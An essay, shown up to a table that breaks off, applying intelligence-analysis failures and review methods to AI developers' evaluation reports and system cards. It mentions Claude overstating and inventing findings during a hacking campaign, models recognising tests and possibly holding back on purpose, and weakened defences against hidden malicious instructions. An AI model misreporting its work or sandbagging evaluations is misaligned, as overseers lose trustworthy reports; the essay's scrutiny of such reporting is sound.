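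In 2023, David Mandel and colleagues reported that people who judged the same item twice were less consistent when its two grades pointed in different directions, as in A5 or E1. These are the cases where separate grades ought to be most useful. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 analysts in Canada and Britain, and only 62% reported being familiar with the code's scales.

The labels are also flawed. A "1" means other sources confirm the information and a "2" means it is probably true, but Samet pointed out that a few sources might confirm each other on something highly improbable.

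AI developers should keep the distinction between source and content, since a respected laboratory can run a weak test. They should not adopt the grades, because many AI evaluators have too short a record to earn better than an F and because, as with confidence levels, the reasons are more useful than the rating.

### What to say about an AI evaluation

STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is AI's closest equivalent to ICD 206. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society before setting out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they ran the model, the results, the comparison with humans, and the conclusions. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement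 and a whole point for meeting its fuller one.

Some of STREAM's requirements correspond directly to the questions an analyst asks about a human source. An analyst considers the source's motives, and a reader of a test report can likewise consider who ran the test and who paid for it. STREAM requires reports to give the affiliations of the people who wrote and graded the test questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. It also helps to know who controls publication. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks before release, has published some of its reports independently of the developers.

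The model version is the equivalent of a source's age. A test on an early version may understate what the released one can do, so STREAM recommends reporting whether the two were identical and, if not, how their capabilities differ. Even the developer can mislabel results. Two days after publishing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labeled with the wrong model's name. It recorded the change in a public changelog, a practice other developers would do well to copy.

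Readers also need to know whether the safeguards were on, because refusals can lower a model's score. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 80.2% on a medical test with images, against 62.3% and 55.0% for two earlier Claude models. On two other tests, Fable 5 scored below OpenAI's GPT-5 because it mostly declined to answer.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 60 right. Its score is 48% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they are excluded. The 80% may be too high, because the refused questions could have been harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers of Fable 5 also had to choose whether to let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer in its place. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded the older model answering on about 8% of its tasks. A danger assessment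 is usually most informative with safeguards off, since an attacker may find a way around them. But removing safeguards can damage a model, and McCaslin and colleagues note that one OpenAI model did better on two such tests with its safeguards in place.

A low score may only mean that evaluators did too little to draw out the model's full ability. This work, called elicitation, includes better prompts, extra tools and repeated attempts. In an invented example from STREAM, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software support, higher limits and the best of five attempts. Developers often leave much simpler settings out of their reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 published results for GPT-5 and found that 202 lacked the temperature (how random the model's answers were), the maximum answer length, or both. Different organisations reported GPT-5 scores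 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the same mathematics test.

The number of tasks or participants determines how much of a score might be luck. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A model that got 23 of 33 questions right would have an interval of about 53% to 83%. Reports should give the best result beside the average, because an attacker may need only one good answer to a dangerous question.

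Scores also mean little without a human comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

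The format of a test can hide a change in capability. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer to each question. When the test's designers asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of o3's system card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

Finally, developers should disclose what they have left out. STREAM accepts withheld details if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen them and vouches for them in the report. Its sample wording for unreported tests is weaker, with an imaginary developer saying that it assessed 12 threat scenarios, cannot describe them for safety reasons, and found no need for a higher risk rating. The developer could safely have added who ran the assessments, on which model version, and how many of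 the 12 scenarios came close to changing the rating.

### How current system cards compare

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025, covering o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria compared, but individual tests scored much lower. The best-documented test in the o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

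Every report missed the same seven criteria. None gave sample questions, full details of elicitation, or an account of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because a developer could supply this information without revealing anything hazardous. The scores should be treated with some caution, because all three authors had helped to write STREAM and the companies had published their reports before it existed. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test.

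In a broader study in 2026, Simula researchers compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They looked at how open each card was and how much outsiders could verify, but did not test any models. They found benchmark results that outsiders could not reproduce, and also found that the new card reported weaker defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input and poorer handling of self-harm risks. The documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines in safety.

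Anthropic disclosed more about test contamination than OpenAI and Google did, but it had stopped publishing certain details. A reader who compared its card only with competitors' cards would have missed this.

Simula also criticised a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. This is a problem for source descriptions as well as for customers, because an outside tester might honestly report a low score without knowing that a safeguard had caused it.

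### A report without indicators

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, with a small number of successful break-ins. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. It described the stages of the attack but published no indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that let defenders check their own networks.

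Several security researchers objected. Kevin Beaumont, a British specialist, thought that existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools the hackers had used, and suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being called out on this. Others wanted to know the basis for blaming China. The news site BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic did not answer its request for technical information. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The day after publication, it corrected its claim about the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The correction included no indicators.

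The researchers had a good case. Anthropic may have had reasons to withhold some indicators, since they can identify victims or reveal how a company detects intruders, but it could have given those reasons. It could also have described its evidence better without publishing any indicators. Anthropic had direct access to the hackers' instructions because they passed through its service. Its view of the victims' networks was presumably less direct and depended partly on what Claude reported, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. With a descriptor, readers would have known whether anyone had confirmed the break-ins with the victims, and whether "80 to 90%" referred to commands, hours or something else.

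### A sample statement for a withheld study

The following source summary statement is about an invented study of whether a model helps people plan dangerous biological work. It follows ICD 206 by weighing the sources against each other, and takes most of its details from STREAM's list.

> Our judgment rests mainly on one controlled study, which an outside laboratory designed and ran between March and May. We paid for the study, but the laboratory could publish its conclusions without our approval. Sixty biology graduates wrote plans for a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one. Half had two hours of training and used the model with its safeguards off, and half used only the internet. Three specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model's users averaged 52 out of 100 and the others averaged 41, a difference of 11 points (95% confidence interval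 2 to 20). The best plan from a model user scored 79. Six specialists who did the same task averaged 74. The study had a control group and independent graders, but it was small and used an earlier version of the model, which we believe was slightly less capable than the one we released. A private test of 120 questions partly conflicts with the study, because the model scored 71% (62% to 78%) and specialists scored 58%. We give this test less weight because answering questions is easier than planning work. We assume that the harmless task is about as hard as the dangerous one. If the harmless task is harder, the study understates the danger. We have withheld the task, the plans and the graders' comments because they could help an attacker. We also ran two pilot studies, with 8 and 10 people, and neither gave a clear result. There were no other studies of this question.

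From this description, an outsider can calculate that the model closed about a third of the 33-point gap between the internet-only group and the higher-scoring specialists. If the specialists' average is treated as exact, the confidence interval runs from 6% to 61% of the gap, so the study can't distinguish trivial help from substantial help. A developer that called this result "no meaningful uplift" would be claiming too much. The final sentence also commits the company to a specific claim, which a former employee could show to be false by revealing a fourth study.

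### Where a description becomes a leak

None of the numbers in the sample would help anyone make a weapon, but more specific descriptions could, as the table shows for the same kind of study.

| Subject | Usually safe | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, training, how the testers recruited them | A specialism so narrow that it identifies the organism |
| Task | Type of work, time allowed, difficulty | The organism, the steps, or the step where most people failed |
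| Results | Average, range, best score | The answers, or scores for each step |
| Safeguards | On or off, hours spent trying to get past them | The method that worked |
| Omissions | Number of studies and general reason for withholding them | A title that reveals an unfamiliar route to a weapon |

Scores for each step deserve particular care because they look harmless but would show an attacker which parts of the work the model can handle and which still need an expert. Overall scores carry a smaller risk, although attackers could use a comparison of several models to choose one. Developers should normally publish that comparison anyway, because the public and regulators need it and attackers can try the models themselves.

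Blacking out a few words may not be enough either. McCaslin and colleagues provide a sample question of about average difficulty for the test, with the pathogen and the laboratory steps removed. This works if many pathogens would fit the remaining text, but if only one would, a specialist can identify it. ISED suggests describing a hazardous dataset, and possibly providing synthetic examples, instead of releasing its contents. A developer could write a new question that requires the same skills but concerns a harmless organism, then have specialists confirm that it is about as hard as the real ones.

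Descriptions that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. One system card might give the general type of organism, a later one might describe the equipment that participants used, and a contractor's job advertisement might reveal the specialism involved. Whoever approves a description therefore needs to check it against everything the developer and its partners have already published about the same study.

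## What intelligence failures show about reports on secret evidence

The US intelligence agencies' October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons included words of likelihood, confidence levels and footnotes for dissenting views, but almost all its judgments were wrong. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and was developing small drones, probably to deliver biological weapons. After the US-led invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

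President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. In its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq, the commission concluded that about the only thing the agencies had got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. The agencies' confidence levels had also misled readers. They had only moderate confidence in their judgment about nuclear weapons but high confidence in their judgment about biological weapons, which depended almost entirely on one man whom no American intelligence officer had questioned.

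### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Senators asked for the estimate in early September 2002, during the debate about going to war, and officials approved it on October 1. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the officers who manage such estimates would ideally have about three months for each. They assembled this one from older papers and skipped the usual panel of outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus".

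The whole estimate depended on the assumption that Saddam Hussein would restart his weapons programmes once UN inspectors left in 1998. This was reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors, and in 1991 the agencies had discovered that it was much closer to a nuclear bomb than they had thought. But analysts stopped testing the assumption. They dismissed informants who denied the weapons existed as lying or ignorant, and when searches found nothing, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding the weapons well.

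The strongest evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. In April 2001, the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type used in bombs. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, published its own analysis the next day and thought another use more likely. Within a month it had found that Iraq already used tubes of the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness to make an 81-millimetre rocket.

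The WMD Commission considered the purpose of the tubes a largely technical question that the agencies could have answered correctly at the time. In 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts dismissed Iraq's statement that they were for rockets as a cover story. In January 2003, CIA contractors spun some tubes to see whether they could survive centrifuge speeds, and the results suggested that they could not. The CIA objected to the method, and the contractors sent a "correction" that the agency found more satisfactory. The CIA had left the Energy Department out of its testing, and a CIA analyst told the Senate committee's staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

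The estimate attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies", but these included two that mainly collect intercepts and satellite images. The four agencies that analyse all types of intelligence were split evenly, with the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) doubting the theory. Only INR rejected the broader claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

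The biological judgment came mainly from Curveball, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany who claimed to have worked on germ-weapon laboratories mounted on trucks. German intelligence questioned him and passed his reports to a US Defense Department service, which thought checking his story was the analysts' job. The analysts checked mainly whether it was detailed and technically plausible. That was apparently all they meant when they called him "credible" in the estimate, but most readers would have taken the word to mean reliable.

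The estimate cited several sources for the mobile laboratories. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them, and three other people one each. The Defense Department had declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts started using it again in July.

The agencies' wording also became firmer while the evidence stayed much the same. In December 2000, they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that production was continuing. In September 2002, CIA director George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed the mobile units.

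There were good reasons to doubt Curveball's story. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks took, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up to fool the satellites. A CIA division chief said that a German official had told him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Senior officials later disagreed about who had heard this warning. The Commission found that the criticism grew milder when people wrote it down and as it rose through the hierarchy. The criticism never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who used Curveball's story at the UN in February 2003. When CIA officers finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was abroad when an accident he claimed to have witnessed supposedly happened.

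The judgment about chemical weapons relied on a longer chain of reasoning. Satellite images showed a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons again, then that Iraqi forces already had the weapons, and then that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this "layering", meaning that analysts built each judgment on the last without carrying its uncertainty forward. If each of the three inferences had an 80% chance of being right, given the one before it, the chance that all three were right would be 51%.

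Analysts also thought they saw more truck activity starting in March 2002, when US satellites began photographing suspect sites more often. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological ones. Curveball's story therefore made both judgments look stronger.

### What the public version left out

On October 4, 2002, three days after finishing the secret estimate, the agencies published a white paper with almost the same key judgments. The Senate committee compared the two documents.

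| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has" some agents | "Iraq has" some agents, for use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun" it again | "Baghdad has begun" it again |
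| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Hidden work | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" | "Baghdad hides large portions" |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department thinks they are probably not nuclear | "Some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for germs, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for germs |
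| Nuclear bomb this decade | Probable, with a pointer to INR's dissent | Probable, with no mention of INR |

The official responsible told the committee's staff that he had avoided "we" as a matter of style, because he didn't know whether the paper would name an author. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that these were assessments. But a 1998 white paper on Iraq hardly used "we" and still expressed uncertainty, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

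Officials said they had left out the names of the dissenting agencies to avoid giving Iraq a believable cover story about rockets. This is a weak excuse, because the white paper mentioned the conventional-weapons theory anyway. Leaving out the names hid only that the theory's supporters included the government's own nuclear experts.

Some caveats had disappeared earlier. Both versions stated that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons. CIA analysts told the committee that they would have preferred "we judge" or "we assess". An INR analyst pointed out that many people read only the key judgments.

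Britain made similar mistakes in the dossier it published on September 24, 2002. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) reproduces the statement in which Lord Butler, who led the official review, presented his findings. He said that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's joint intelligence judgments, had warned in its secret assessments that the evidence was thin, but the dossier left those warnings out. The dossier also repeated a report that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, which Butler thought was too unclear to include in that form.

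A government specialist, Brian Jones, and his staff had objected to parts of the dossier. Their superiors overruled them on the basis of an intelligence report that the specialists were not allowed to see. Butler found that the specialists' concerns were justified and that they should have seen the report. He also thought it was a mistake to put the committee's name on the dossier, because it led people to trust the intelligence more than it warranted.

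### Who wanted the answer

Neither US inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments on Iraq's weapons, and Butler found no deliberate distortion. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the abrupt change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Cirincione (2005) pointed out that, according to the WMD Commission's own report, the CIA moved two analysts out of their jobs for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability.

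The critics have a point, because leaders can get the answer they want without ordering anyone to write it. Analysts who see a doubter lose a job can infer that disagreeing would put their own jobs at risk. Political leaders can also claim more than their analysts do. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes the Senate committee's 2008 finding that intelligence available at the time did not support several of the Bush administration's specific claims about Iraq's weapons.

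### Cuba in 1962 and Israel in 1973

On September 19, 1962, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They saw that it would gain a military advantage, but thought the move was "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything the Soviets had tried. The first missiles had already arrived. American spy planes had not photographed the interior of western Cuba for more than a month before October 14, when one of them found the launch sites.

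The analysts mainly assumed that Soviet leaders would judge the risk as Washington did. Even the claim about past practice was false. The historians Matthias Uhl and Vladimir Ivkin later showed that the Soviet Union had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959. The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected the truth because he thought the new anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba must be there to protect something valuable. He was on his honeymoon in France when the agencies approved the estimate, and the cables he sent did not change it.

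Sherman Kent, whose board wrote the estimate, later argued that the Soviet leaders had made the mistake, and that no method can reliably predict an opponent's blunder. He was partly right, since a forecast can be reasonable even if the event it called unlikely happens. But judging the event unlikely was a poor reason to go without photographs when the consequences of being wrong were so serious.

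Israeli military intelligence made a similar error before Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, 1973. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This belief, which Israelis still call "the concept", came partly from an excellent source close to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and had once been correct. Sadat dropped his condition about weapons in late 1972, but the analysts continued to assume it held. They interpreted Egypt's troop movements as an exercise and attributed Syria's to fear of an Israeli attack.

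According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, Israel's defence minister and the army's chief of staff believed that special listening devices in Egypt were switched on and had picked up no sign of war. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had not switched them on. AI developers can give readers the same false reassurance if they report that monitoring found no incidents but don't make clear how much of the monitoring was running.

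### Russian interference, published without the evidence

In January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, published a public version of their secret joint assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine trust in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that Russia had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in that judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence. The agencies told readers that the conclusions matched those of the secret version but that they had left out much of the supporting information.

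This was better than the 2002 white paper, because the public could see which agency had doubts. But readers learned very little about the sources. In May 2017, the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, told senators that he had chosen moderate confidence because the judgment lacked the level and variety of sourcing he wanted. Readers would have learned a good deal from a sentence like this in the original report, and it would not have exposed anyone.

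Reviewers who saw the secret evidence have disagreed about that judgment. In April 2020, the Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee published a bipartisan review that found the assessment coherent and well supported. The committee found no political pressure on the analysts and thought the agencies had justified their different confidence levels. The main objection came from Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee, who argued in a report declassified in 2025 that the "aspired" judgment depended on one unclear fragment of a sentence. The public could not settle the matter by reading the Senate's review, because so much of it was redacted.

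The CIA published its own short tradecraft review in July 2025. The reviewers called the overall assessment defensible and did not dispute the quality of the main secret report behind the "aspired" judgment, but they thought moderate confidence would have been more appropriate. They criticised the rushed schedule, the tight limits on who could see the evidence and the unusual involvement of agency heads. John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2016, had supported including a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump, over the objections of senior CIA staff. The summary went into an annex, but a reference in the main text made it look like support for the "aspired" judgment.

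Critics of the CIA review noted that its sponsor, John Ratcliffe, was Trump's appointee and had long attacked the Russia investigation. His public comments were also harsher than the review itself. But the 2017 assessment's sponsor also had an interest, since President Obama ordered it after his party lost the election. The most persuasive result is therefore that reviewers with different political incentives saw the evidence and neither group rejected the finding that Russia had interfered. The confidence level for the "aspired" judgment is still in dispute.

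### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

From late 2021, the US and British governments repeatedly and publicly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They gave troop numbers, possible invasion routes and the name of a politician Moscow was considering as a new leader in Kyiv. On February 18, 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack. Russia invaded six days later.

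Many people had doubted the warnings, partly because they remembered Iraq. On February 3, the State Department said that Russia was planning a fake video of an attack as a pretext for war. When a reporter, Matt Lee, asked for the declassified evidence, the spokesman replied that he had just delivered it. Other governments had seen the same troops but disagreed about Putin's intentions. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, later said that French intelligence had thought Russia had too much to lose from an invasion, which was much like the American reasoning about Cuba in 1962.

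The warnings became easier to believe because outsiders could check part of them. Private companies sold satellite images of the Russian forces, and people near the border posted videos of military convoys. The governments had also made specific predictions that would prove right or wrong within weeks, so a bluff would have embarrassed them. But the invasion did not confirm every disclosure. NBC News reported in April 2022 that US officials had released some intelligence in which they had low confidence, partly to deter Russia. American analysts had also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

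An AI developer can similarly make a claim about secret software flaws more believable by setting a date to publish the details, because readers can then check the claim. They have no such way to check a general statement that a model is safe.

### The same mistakes in a developer's report

Layering is a particular danger for AI developers because they release models often and compare each one with the last. Suppose a developer finds that model A is well below a danger threshold, then reports that B is only slightly more capable than A, and C only slightly more capable than B. Each comparison may be fair, but nobody has tested C against the threshold. If "slightly" can mean up to 15%, C could be 32% more capable than A. The developer should state when it last tested a model directly against the threshold and how much uncertainty has built up since.

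AI developers can just as easily count one source twice. A system card might cite an internal test, a contractor's study and an outside institute's review, all of which used the same questions and the same AI model to grade the answers. If the grader misses a certain kind of dangerous answer, all three will miss it. A useful check is to remove the most important source and see what remains. A CIA official did this for Curveball in December 2002 and found that, without him, the biological weapons case would have one other human source "but not much more". That phrase should have been in the estimate, and developers could include a similar sentence for each major safety claim.

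The satellite mistake has a close equivalent in incident reports. Suppose a company reviews 2% of its model's conversations and finds 40 serious incidents, then reviews 5% the next quarter and finds 100. It has found more than twice as many incidents, but the estimated rate is the same. A company that cut its monitoring could report an equally misleading drop in incidents.

Caveats can disappear each time someone shortens a text. When a finding passes from a full risk report to a redacted version, then to a system card's summary and a launch announcement, someone may cut "in our tests" or "on an earlier version" to save space. The developer should keep the most important caveat in the same sentence as the claim, and have the specialist who wrote the finding approve the shortest version. Before publication, someone who can see the full report should also compare it with the public one, which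 the Senate committee did only afterward.

A release date or a competitor's launch is likely to put pressure on an AI company, and that pressure may affect which results the company questions. If staff rerun only the tests that come out badly, as the CIA's contractors in effect did with Iraq's aluminum tubes, chance alone will eventually produce some better scores. The same thing happens when a developer runs ten tests and publishes one pass. Reports should therefore give the number of runs and the reason for each repeat.

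The hardest lesson to apply is that when evidence can be read either way, an AI company and its critics should say in advance what result would change their minds. Analysts studying Iraq treated the absence of weapons as proof of concealment, and a critic could treat every good test result as proof that the model was hiding its abilities. That suspicion has some basis, because some models can recognise tests. But if no result would change either side's mind, the test doesn't contribute to the conclusion, and the report should not cite it as support.

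### Reforms and their results

Congress reorganised the US intelligence agencies under a new Director of National Intelligence in 2004, and ICD 203 followed in 2007. By then, the heads of the collecting agencies also had to submit formal assessments of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources behind each national estimate. The Defense Department's human-intelligence service began attaching fabrication or recall notices to the original reports, so that analysts no longer had to remember which sources had been discredited. Britain created a professional head of intelligence analysis to set standards across its agencies.

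These changes address specific causes of the Iraq failure, and the 2017 assessment suggests that some of them worked. It included confidence levels and named the agency that was less sure. But the CIA's own reviewers found a rushed schedule and restricted access to evidence, which were also problems in 2002.

There is little public evidence that the reforms have made judgments more accurate. The agencies don't publish most of their assessments, and a single success or failure proves little. It is also difficult to check whether analysts follow the standards. In 2019, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues found that individual raters applied the standards inconsistently to the same reports, although the combined scores of at least three raters were much more reliable.

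Procedures also help only if people use them. The agencies had red teams and devil's advocates before the Iraq war, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that anyone had used them to question whether Iraq's weapons programmes were active.

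## Challenging a report before it is released

Red-team review is an assigned attempt to find flaws in a report's reasoning. For AI developers, "red-teaming" usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, such as a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Someone reviewing the report might instead notice that the authors called those safeguards strong after only 30 attempts to break them. Intelligence agencies have tried several ways of organising this kind of review, with mixed results.

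### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against a draft whether or not they think it is wrong. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in the late sixteenth century appointed an official to argue against each proposed saint. In an intelligence agency, the advocate starts from the same evidence as the authors, identifies the assumptions behind their main judgment and makes the strongest case for the opposite judgment. The authors then answer the objections or change the draft.

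CIA director William Colby wanted a permanent system of devil's advocacy after American analysts failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, describes how the plan failed. Officials told Colby's staff that role-playing drives people to extreme positions, and that policymakers would not know what to do with an objection the agency did not believe. The staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. In February 1975, General Samuel Wilson proposed, as a compromise, appointing an advocate only for a paper that was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

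Wilson's test would suit AI developers, who don't have time to challenge every line of a system card. Under the test, they would challenge a claim that a model is below a weapons threshold, but usually not a routine coding score.

Israel's military intelligence directorate created a devil's advocate office after the 1973 war. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) explains how the office worked when Kuperwasser ran the directorate's research division. Experienced officers wrote papers against the division's assessments and sent them straight to the director and all major decision-makers, which made the papers hard to suppress. The officers also wrote about disasters that nobody thought likely. Any other analyst could write a "different opinion" memo, but few did.

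The office has been right on important occasions without changing the outcome. Before the 2006 Lebanon war, it argued that the armed group Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles. According to *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, naval intelligence disagreed, so an Israeli ship sailed off Lebanon with its anti-missile system off, and a missile killed four people on board.

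In September 2023, the head of the IDF's devil's advocate unit warned four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to a television report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were papers sent to military and political leaders. Hamas attacked on October 7. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* adds that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff and that senior officials ignored both papers. It recommends training all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on a few appointed contrarians.

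The officials were badly wrong, but people have a reason to discount an appointed critic. If one assessment in twenty is seriously wrong and the advocate objects to all twenty, a leader who ignores every objection will be right nineteen times. Leaders therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that an advocate disagrees, and they have to judge the argument itself. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Israeli institute INSS of a book about the office, reports that the office's effectiveness depended heavily on how far the intelligence chief trusted its head. The book's standard for the office is whether it makes analysts compete and expose their assumptions, not whether its own forecasts come true. This is a fair standard for people whose job is to disagree, but it also makes failure hard to detect.

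The Dutch defence intelligence service set up a similar office in 2008. Claver's *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence* describes a small team with full access to information that reports to the service's director. In its early years, the team reviewed dozens of finished reports a year and discussed its criticisms with the analysts. It tries to offer genuine criticism based on investigation instead of staged disagreement, which avoids some of the problems that Colby's officials foresaw. Some departments resented the team when it began to assess how they were run. In *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*, Claver and van de Meeberg (2021) concluded that the team gave managers valuable feedback, but Claver is not a neutral judge because he holds the devil's advocate post himself.

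### Competing teams

A more ambitious approach is to give the same evidence to a second team and ask for its own conclusions. The best-known attempt began when a board of outside advisers to President Ford decided that National Intelligence Estimates were understating Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outsiders examine the secret evidence. The outsiders formed three "B" teams, covering missile accuracy, air defences and Soviet objectives. They and the agencies' analysts wrote their drafts separately, then met to argue about them.

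The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes real give-and-take in the two technical teams' discussions and a clear improvement in the work. The committee was much more critical of the team on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, which is what most people now mean by "Team B". That team's members held such similar views that the outcome was "predetermined". The agencies also sent fairly junior analysts to debate prominent experts, and someone leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

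Some senators on the committee disagreed about what this meant. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates gloomier. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose sceptics, because their task was to find out why earlier estimates had missed the Soviet build-up. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work without asking which was more accurate.

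Later evidence went against Team B's forecasts. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a critical opinion piece, gives the actual number as 235. A 1989 review found that the CIA's own annual estimates had substantially overstated the Soviet threat, so Team B had been pushing them further in the wrong direction. Its defenders value its criticism of the agencies' methods more than its forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that US analysts still have some of the bad habits Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation. Team B could have been right about those habits and still made worse forecasts than the agencies.

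An AI developer that wants a second team should therefore give it a narrow technical question, such as whether an automated grader is missing dangerous answers. If the question is as broad as "is this model safe?", whoever picks the reviewers could easily determine the answer in advance, whether that is a company choosing optimists or a critic choosing pessimists.

### Competing hypotheses

A single analyst can use the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst discards evidence that fits every explanation equally well and chooses the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies.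 The analyst then checks whether the choice depends on one or two items and names future observations that would change it.

Suppose a model scores low on a test of hacking ability. Each percentage in this invented example is the chance of seeing that piece of evidence if the explanation were true.

| Evidence | The model lacks the ability | The test did not draw the ability out | The model held back on purpose |
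|---|---|---|---|
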